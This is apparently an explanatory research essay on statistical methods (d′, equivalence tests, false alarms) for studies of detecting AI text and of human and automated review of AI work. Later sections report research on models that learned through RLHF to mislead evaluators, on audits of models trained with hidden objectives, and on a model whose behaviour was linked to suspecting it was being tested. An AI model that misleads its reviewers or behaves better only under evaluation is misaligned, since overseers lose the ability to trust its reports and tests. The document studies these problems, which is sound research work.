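The ρ of 0.05 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. The success rates that Tabach gives for individual essays suggest a ρ of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, although the paper leaves out about two-thirds of those rates. The result would stay significant at the 5% level only if ρ were below about 0.013.

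Tabach names the analysis that would settle the matter, a mixed-effects logistic regression with crossed random intercepts for judge and document. "Crossed" means that each judge reads several documents and each document has several judges. The model would need a term for both essays in a pair. It should also have one for the writer, because nearly everyone wrote two essays and only some writers saw the warning, so the experiment is essentially comparing 12 writers with nine.

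Tabach defends the finding by noting that the preference for warned writers appears in essays both for and against remote work, and at most levels of confidence and reading speed. This is weak support, because all these comparisons come from the same 21 writers. If the warned group happened to include a few people with a more natural style, all the comparisons would lean the same way. Leaving out the one writer who never messaged the chatbot reduces the count to 949 of 1,821 choices, for which p is 0.07 even if every choice is independent.

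### Showing that people cannot tell the difference

A p-value of 0.26 doesn't show that Tabach's judges were guessing. A non-significant result may mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to find one. Researchers often wrongly conclude from such a result that there is no effect (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*).

The mistake is common in research on AI text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news texts and concluded from a p-value above 0.05 that people cannot reliably distinguish machine-written texts from human-written ones. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI content. Seventeen of them did not show with confidence that people do better than chance, but their accuracy rates ranged from 28% to 67%. The 67% came from six runners and coaches who judged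 training plans. Counting each judge as one observation, as Ramos does, gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 90% for that study, which is compatible with guessing but also with considerable skill.

An equivalence test assesses whether any difference is too small to matter, rather than whether a difference exists. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter. For pairs, this might be anything outside 40–60% correct. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true rate below 40% and the other to rule out a true rate above 60%. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can claim that any difference is too small to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the researcher can get the same answer by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the chosen margin.

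This approach gives a less favourable result for Llama-3.1 in the three-party Turing test than the published one. Undergraduates picked Llama with the persona as the human in 49 of 108 games, or 45%. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because it is not significantly below 50%. They acknowledge that this means confirming a null result, and rely on ELIZA's poor score to show that judges could detect a difference, but that score shows only that the test could detect a large one. The 90% interval for Llama is 37% to 53%, which extends below 40%, the lower limit if the margin is 10 points either side of 50%. Adding the Prolific workers' games gives an interval of 51% to 61%, which extends just above the upper limit of 60%. The second interval does rule out that judges could usually spot Llama, but to support a claim that Llama is indistinguishable from a person, an interval must fall within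 both limits.

The result is better for the therapy study, where people were right about 54% of the time overall. With the 18 scenarios as the unit of analysis, the 90% interval is 50% to 57%. That would support equivalence with a margin of 10 points, but not five.

The narrower the margin, the more answers the study needs. If judges really are guessing, these numbers of independent pairs give an 80% chance of showing it:

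| Margin around 50% | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 210 |
| 5 points | 860 |
| 3 points | 2,380 |

Researchers should multiply these numbers by the design effect they expect. For single essays, they should test H − F, because 50% is not the benchmark.

The margin should reflect what a difference would mean in practice. A score of 60% in pairs, 10 points above chance, corresponds to a d′ of 0.36. A teacher with that sensitivity who accused 5% of honest students would catch about 10% of machine-written essays. Most schools would consider that useless, so a 10-point margin is defensible for that purpose. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this is about a fifth of a standard deviation and smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators.

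Choosing the margin after seeing the data defeats the purpose of having one, because some margin will always be wide enough. A researcher who didn't fix a margin beforehand can still report the smallest one that the data would satisfy, which is about 12.5 points for Llama and the undergraduates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures as "exclusion bounds", which rule out larger effects without establishing equivalence, and calls a result inconclusive if the bound is wider than any sensible margin.

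In very large studies, even a trivial effect differs significantly from chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials. At that size, significant results, like non-significant ones, need to be compared with a margin that separates trivial effects from meaningful ones.

### Hit or false-alarm rates of 0 and 1

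The opening section's correction for these rates replaces 0 errors with half an error and leaves all other counts unchanged. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four cells (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), even if none is empty. The corrected hit rate is (hits + 0.5)/(machine items + 1), and the false-alarm rate is corrected the same way.

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compared the log-linear and half-error rules in simulated experiments of 20 to 400 trials, with 10,000 runs for each condition. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and its average estimate of d′ was always too low, so it is the more cautious choice. The half-error rule's average could be too high or too low. Both rules did badly when observers strongly favoured one answer. For an observer with a true d′ of 1 who gave false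 alarms on 95% of the trials without a signal, the half-error rule produced an average d′ of only 0.56 from 100 trials. By symmetry, the same would happen with a judge who calls nearly every essay "human".

*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* reports that the reader discussed in the section on answer formats caught 24 of 30 AI-generated research introductions from a basic prompt and all 30 from a prompt that described how such introductions are usually structured. The reader also mistook six of 60 human introductions for AI text. Counting these as false alarms, the log-linear rule gives a d′ of 2.05 for the first set and 3.39 for the second. The half-error rule gives 3.41 for the second, so the choice of rule hardly matters here.

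The small number of trials matters more than the choice of correction. Thirty hits out of 30 are compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 90%, which would make d′ about 2.6, and no correction can remove that uncertainty. Researchers should apply the same correction to every judge and condition, say which one they used, and avoid interpreting small differences between judges with near-perfect scores.

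Hautus also recommends asking for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. On a scale from "sure it is human" to "sure it is AI", several cut-offs provide usable rates even if one does not, and the analyst can merge neighbouring categories that are empty.

### What to report

Very few studies report enough data for readers to recalculate the results. Ramos found that most of the 30 studies in the review gave only a pooled percentage, which doesn't show how individual judges did. Where counts are available, readers can catch mistakes. For Llama's games with undergraduates, Jones and Bergen report P = 0.08 with a z of −0.961, but the one-sided value for that z is 0.17. The error doesn't change their conclusion, which readers can check against the published wins and losses.

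The best thing to publish is a file with one row for each answer, giving the judge, the item, its true source and the response. The report itself should state:

- the share of machine items, and what judges knew about it
- the exact wording of the instructions, the question and the possible answers
- hits and false alarms separately, as counts, with any "unsure" answers
- the number of catch trials of each kind and every answer to them
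- how many judges and answers the researchers excluded, under which rules, and the results without those exclusions
- the number of judges, the number of different items, and how many answers each judge gave and each item received

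## Testing people who review AI work for faults

A programmer who checks AI-written code before it goes into a product already knows that a machine wrote it, and has to decide whether it works. This is still much like judging an essay. The reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious the code looks and flags it if the impression passes a cut-off. The same measurements therefore apply, with faulty work in place of the machine essays and clean items, which contain no fault, in place of the human ones:

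| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty item | hit | miss |
| Clean item | false alarm | correct approval |

Here, H is the share of faulty items that reviewers flag, F is the share of clean items that they flag, and a positive criterion means that reviewers are reluctant to flag. A clean item corresponds to the blank trial in a hearing test. If every item in a study is faulty, the study can't measure F, and a reviewer who flags everything without reading it gets a perfect score.

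Reviewers can also flag a faulty item for the wrong reason, for example by complaining about a line of code that works and missing the actual bug. Researchers should therefore ask reviewers where the fault is, and count a hit only if they point to it.

### What a flag is worth when faults are rare

Suppose that reviewers flag 90% of faulty items and 20% of clean ones, which gives a d′ of 2.1. They check 1,000 items:

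| | 50% of items are faulty | 1% of items are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Clean items flagged | 100 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 4% |
| Faulty items approved | 50 | 1 |
| Share of approved items that are faulty | 11% | 0.1% |

These reviewers would look reliable in a study where half the items are faulty, but in a product where 1% of answers are faulty, 96% of their flags would be wrong. For half of their flags to be right in that product, they could flag only 0.9% of clean items. Doing so while still catching 90% of the faults requires a d′ of 3.6.

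*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools are used by millions of teachers. MagicSchool checks its AI's output with 21 automatic evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure. At first only 0.6% of their flags were right, and analysts had to spend time checking the false ones. After changes to the evaluators removed 99% of the confirmed false alarms, 49% of flags were right.

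The revised evaluators still caught every example in a test set of obvious failures, but each evaluator had only 12 to 79 examples. By the formula in the previous section, catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22%, and catching 79 out of 79 is compatible with a rate of up to 4%. The examples were also deliberately obvious, so they can't show whether the evaluators now miss more of the subtle failures.

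Accuracy is a poor score when most of the work is clean, just as it is when machine items are rare. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic evaluators of AI agents with human labels of whether each agent had followed policy. After weighting, the evaluators matched the labels 60–67% of the time. Labeling every case "compliant" would have matched 69% of the time. The interval for the 69% figure is wide (59% to 78%), so the evaluators may not be worse than this simple rule, but their agreement with the labels is no evidence that they are better.

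The same study reports both error rates for a language model that judged whether agents had completed their tasks correctly. The model passed 40% of the attempts that people had judged incorrect and failed 2% of those they had judged correct, which gives a d′ of about 2.4 and a criterion of 0.9. It separates good attempts from bad ones fairly well but is strongly biased towards passing them, so a stricter pass mark might catch many more failures.

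### Making sure that clean items are clean

A researcher can confirm that a student wrote an essay by watching the student write it, but it is harder to confirm that a piece of work has no faults. Similarly, Wolfe (2016) remarks in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that it is surprisingly hard to get radiologists to agree that a "normal" chest X-ray shows nothing suspicious.

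If a supposedly clean item has a hidden fault, a reviewer who finds it will seem to have raised a false alarm. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers that either repeated or avoided a planted false claim. The judges flagged some of the answers that avoided the claim. People checked 25 of these apparent false alarms and found a different, real error in 22 of the answers. Two others had the wrong label, and one was unclear.

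One solution is to have experts check every flag on a clean item. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems reviewed scientific papers, including 15 clean copies from each of two fields, and a panel decided which flags on those copies were clearly false. For the machine learning papers, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 flags were clearly false. With a more structured prompt, 9 of 69 were. The share of false flags rose from 9% to 13%, although the number per paper fell from 0.8 to 0.6. Someone deciding whether to believe a flag needs to know the share, but the number per paper matters more to an author who has to answer every false flag.

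It takes less work to make two versions of each item. Half of the reviewers read the original summary of a contract, and the other half read a copy in which the researcher has changed one figure. If 60% of reviewers flag the altered figure and 5% flag the original, d′ for that figure is 1.9, whatever other faults the summary contains.

A reviewer with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct figure would flag at least one in 64% of error-free summaries containing 20 figures, if the flags were independent. Long documents can therefore produce many more false alarms than short ones, even if the reviewer judges each detail equally well.

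### Early experiments with model-written critiques

OpenAI ran two influential experiments on whether AI can help people find faults in AI work. In the first, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people criticised summaries of stories and articles. A language model had written some of the summaries, and people had written the rest, including some with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. For half of the reviews, the reviewer also saw up to eight criticisms from a model. Reviewers found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time with this help and 27% without it.

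Reviewers were told to write as many different criticisms as they could, and none of the study's summaries had been certified as faultless, so nobody could score well by leaving a good summary alone. The model also had to produce criticisms even when a summary was perfect, so a reviewer with a perfect summary would have seen only bad criticisms. But reviewers also saw the model's own estimate of how helpful each criticism was, which may have protected them a little from the bad ones.

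Because reviewers might accept invalid criticisms, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the flawed summaries to judge each criticism. They considered 71% of the criticisms valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't. But reviewers with help also wrote more criticisms, with an average of 0.96 valid ones per summary instead of 0.62. By these figures, invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, or roughly 70%.

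Reviewers found something to criticise in 78% of the model-written summaries when they had help and 54% when they did not. Some of this increase must come from real faults that unaided reviewers missed, but without fault-free summaries it is impossible to tell how much comes from false alarms.

In the second experiment, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on programs that ChatGPT had written. They tested it on one set of programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs, and another with bugs that people had already caught. CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

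Every program in both test sets contained a known bug, which favors a critic that always finds something to complain about. McAleese and colleagues measured spurious complaints by asking contractors whether each critique contained a nitpick or a fake problem. CriticGPT's critiques contained more of both than critiques by people, and critiques by people working with CriticGPT fell in between. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also included more invented ones, much as a lower cut-off raises both hits and false alarms. Because all the programs had bugs, these ratings can't show how often a reviewer with CriticGPT's help would reject a program that works.

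The two sets also contained different kinds of bug. Inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find, whereas the other set contained only bugs that somebody had already found. Neither hit rate is a safe estimate for naturally occurring ChatGPT bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

McAleese and colleagues came closest to using clean items when they had CriticGPT review a large number of ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person re-examined the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

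These percentages are hard to compare because the 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT picked out. If it had picked out a quarter of the "flawless" answers, its critiques would have led people to mark down 6% of the whole set, no more than a second contractor did without help. Nobody had established which answers really were flawless either, so some of the lowered ratings may be for good answers that a persuasive but mistaken critique made look bad.

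A smaller experiment in the same paper used a forced choice. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, knew that one was correct, and had 20 minutes to choose it without running the code. Critiques from a model did not help them significantly. This may be because being more suspicious in general would not help reviewers who must reject exactly one solution in each pair. McAleese and colleagues instead attribute the result to bugs that were too hard for the critics to spot. Both explanations may be true, and testing the format's effect would require using the same programs in both formats.

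### Reviewers who approve wrong answers

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model trained this way might learn to give better answers, or just to sound more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the second possibility with a mixture of correct and incorrect outputs (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

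In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned more money for correct decisions, whether they approved a good output or rejected a bad one, so the payment, unlike Saunders and colleagues' instructions, didn't favour suspicion.

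Wen and colleagues used two reward systems for the questions. One imitated people's judgements of this kind of answer, and the other imitated people's general preferences between chatbots.

| | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | Mistaken evaluations of all outputs | Change in approvals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41% and 65% | 43% and 59% | +6.0 |
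| Questions, general reward | 47% and 70% | 41% and 48% | +9.4 |
| Programs | 30% and 48% | 31% and 46% | +14.3 |

Wen and colleagues call the figures in the first column "false positive" rates because they count an approval as a positive. When the reviewer's job is to find faults, these are miss rates. Different studies can use "false positive" for opposite mistakes, so it helps to check what each one counts as a positive before comparing them.

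To tell whether the evaluators had lost sensitivity or only become more lenient, one needs F, the share of correct outputs that they rejected. The main results don't give F separately, but they contain enough to estimate how it changed. If a is the share of outputs that are correct and M is the miss rate,

mistaken evaluations = (1 − a)M + aF

approvals = (1 − a)M + a(1 − F)

Subtracting the second from the first gives *a*(2*F* − 1). RLHF hardly changed how often the model was correct, so *a* stayed about the same, and any change in this difference comes from *F*.

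For programs, mistaken evaluations rose by 14.4 points and approvals by 14.3, so F, the share of correct outputs that evaluators rejected, barely moved. If about half of the outputs for the questions were correct, F fell by about two points with the general reward and rose by about ten with the task-specific one. If the evaluators had only become more lenient, they would have rejected far fewer correct outputs in all three cases. The estimate is rough, but it supports Wen and colleagues' conclusion that RLHF made the outputs harder to evaluate.

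The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each, and the evaluators worked under time pressure, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for current models and professional reviewers. The design is still worth copying, provided the researcher also publishes the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject.

### Experts who check an AI's ratings

*EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates videos of teaching. Experts recorded how far they agreed with each of its ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of 1.1 and a criterion of 0.7.

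The experts were therefore fairly reluctant to disagree with the AI. With the same skill and a cut-off at the midpoint, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also disputed 29% of the correct outputs. They noticed 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so a researcher could make the same experts look careful or careless by choosing the size of the planted errors.

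The experts' false-alarm rate is half that of the reviewers in the worked example, but they also caught only half as many faults. The ratio of H to F is therefore about 4.5 in both cases, and at a given fault rate, the predictive value depends only on this ratio. If 1% of the outputs were wrong, only 4% of the experts' flags would be right, the same as for the reviewers.

Reviewers who disagree with an AI also don't always act on it. In the same experiment, reviewers made revisions after 21% of the ratings that involved a planted error and 17% of those that involved a correct output. A study of oversight should record what reviewers finally do as well as what they think of the AI's work, because a fault that a reviewer notices but doesn't correct still reaches the user.

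### Auditing a model that may have no hidden objective

Sometimes the item under review is a whole model. Researchers train a model to pursue an objective that its users wouldn't want, then challenge auditors to discover the objective. If every auditor gets such a model and knows it, the exercise has no clean items.

This matters less if auditors have to name the objective. A model could have any of thousands of hidden objectives, so an auditor who names the right one almost certainly didn't guess. But the result still doesn't show how far to trust an auditor who reports a hidden objective in a model that nobody has tampered with. Ordinary models have many quirks, such as flattering users or dodging certain questions. An auditor who is sure there is something to find could infer a hidden objective from these quirks, much as witnesses choose someone from a line-up that doesn't include the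 culprit.

The best control is a model given the same training except for the part that instils the objective. The instructions should state that a model may have no hidden objective, and auditors should say whether there is one and, if so, what it is. If auditors report a hidden objective in nine of ten altered models and seven of ten unaltered ones, their d′ for detecting one is only about 0.8, even if they name the right objective in most of the altered models. Such auditors would be useful for investigating a model already under suspicion, but a poor choice for deciding which models to suspect.

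Ten audits of unaltered models are also very few. Even if none produced a false report, the true rate could be as high as 26%. A thorough audit takes a lot of work, so research groups would probably have to use the same materials and pool their results to get a useful estimate.

### Planting faults in everyday review

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. An employer can try to keep reviewers alert by inserting probes, which are items known to be faulty, into their normal work.

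Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners with a system called threat image projection. It adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted a fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard need further training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

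Becker and colleagues mention research in which detection improved at airports with the system compared with airports without it, and screeners found their work more engaging. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since airports that adopted the system may have differed in other ways. Screeners' performance data are also secret for security reasons, so outsiders can't easily check how much the system helps.

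Becker and colleagues tested probes in four laboratory experiments. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials, and students got no feedback on their answers to these. One group also saw 50 probes, each containing a T. After each probe, a red circle showed where the T had been. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when the session included probes, and their false alarm rate stayed at about 1–2%.

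The benefit depended on what the probes contained. In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the probes contained the same letter, students found that letter more often but got no better at finding the other. Eye movements in a third experiment suggest why. When most of the probes contained a T, students looked first at shapes resembling a T but didn't inspect significantly more shapes in total.

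In the fourth experiment, students found 74% of real targets when the session included probes and 69% when it didn't. This improvement didn't differ significantly between students who got feedback on the probes and those who didn't. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because students who got it found more targets overall. But that advantage didn't depend significantly on whether the session included probes, so it may partly reflect a difference between the two groups of students.

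Becker and colleagues believe that probes improved sensitivity, because hits rose without a rise in false alarms. But they acknowledge that false alarms were too rare to calculate d′. If students gave false alarms on 1% of the displays without a target, a lower cut-off alone could raise hits from 69% to 74% while raising false alarms only to about 1.5%. The experiment could easily have missed that increase, which is less than one extra false alarm per student in 120 such displays. The eye movements are better evidence that probes did more than lower the cut-off.

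The false alarms are easier to see in harder tasks. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two ways of using the same amount of screening time. In the first, two people examined every image and a third settled any disagreement, as in the breast-screening service in Victoria, Australia. In the second, one person examined each image and used the time saved to examine extra images with fake targets, followed by feedback. Reviewers then checked the suspicious images. Participants knew about the fakes, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

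When the targets were letters, adding fake ones led people to find more of the real ones, and there was weak evidence of better sensitivity. When the targets were blurred discs, which looked more like tumours, hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to around 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with double screening. Chen and Howe decided they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. Most of their participants were students, and only 14 people did the initial search in each experiment, so a moderate benefit for professionals remains possible.

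Telling people that they miss too much has a similar effect. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) asked people without medical training to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which had one. After each block, some participants read made-up feedback saying that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing around 40%. These participants missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group without feedback, with no significant difference in d′.

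Probes can easily send reviewers the same message, because every probe is faulty and can reveal only misses. Adding known clean items would reveal false alarms too, but it might not prevent them. When Kunar and colleagues gave participants false feedback about both kinds of mistake, misses didn't fall and false alarms still rose. Accurate feedback on particular items might work better, but that experiment didn't test it.

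### Using planted faults with AI work

Reviewing AI work is usually more like looking for blurred tumours than for a T among Ls, because a fault can be hard to tell from an unusual but correct answer. The safest assumption is therefore that probes will increase false alarms as well as hits.

Suppose a team checks 1,000 AI answers a week, ten of which are faulty. Before the team uses probes, it flags 70% of the faulty answers and 5% of the clean ones. With probes, it flags 78% and 8%. Its d′ is the same, but its cut-off for flagging an answer is lower. Each week the team then catches about 0.8 more faults and raises about 30 more false alarms, or about 37 extra false alarms for each extra fault caught. This may be well worth it if a fault could mean the wrong dose of a drug, but probably isn't if it would mean a clumsy sentence in an email. The time spent on probes might also achieve more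 if it were used to have a second person check some of the answers.

Probes should resemble the faults that reviewers most need to catch. If all the planted faults are wrong numbers, reviewers may get better at checking numbers but no better at noticing invented quotations. Real mistakes reported by users are a good source of probes, with the details changed. The set of probes will need updating when a new model replaces the old one, because the new model may make different mistakes. It should also include some kinds of fault that nobody has seen yet, although Becker and colleagues' results give little reason to think this will help reviewers catch kinds that the set leaves out.

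Probes are more dependable for measuring reviewers than for improving them. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 probes, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so one week's results are rarely enough to compare two people. The result also describes the planted faults, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Evaluators can compare it with the share of later complaints that concern answers the reviewer had approved. A sudden rise in complaints while probe scores stay high suggests that the probes no longer match the real faults, though the comparison won't give an exact hit rate.

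A team that also includes known clean items can estimate the share of its live answers that are faulty, using the same formula as for the share of machine items, p = (q − F)/(H − F). If reviewers flag 8% of live answers (q), 78% of probes (H) and 5% of clean items (F), about 4% of live answers are faulty. But if reviewers catch only half of the real faults, the figure is nearly 7%. Probes that are easier to catch than real faults therefore make the AI look more reliable than it is.

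Reviewers should know that the work may contain planted faults, but not which items contain them. Chen and Howe told their participants about the fakes because a real screening service couldn't deceive its radiologists. Planted faults should look like the rest of the work because, as with gold items on crowdsourcing platforms, a probe that reviewers can recognise is useless. The system must also record every planted fault and remove them all after the review, since any that the reviewer misses could otherwise end up in the product.

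### When the AI suspects a test

The AI under review may also suspect that it is being tested and behave better than it normally would. Anthropic looked for such suspicion in audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audits linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Anthropic models. The company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. The 43% is a hit rate, with no matching false-alarm rate to show how often the same suspicion shapes the model's choices in ordinary work. If that rate is 35%, the model can barely tell tests from real use (a d′ of about 0.2). If it is only 2%, the model can tell them apart fairly well (a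 d′ of 1.9), and its good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. To estimate the false-alarm rate, researchers would have to look for the same suspicion in a sample of the model's ordinary work.
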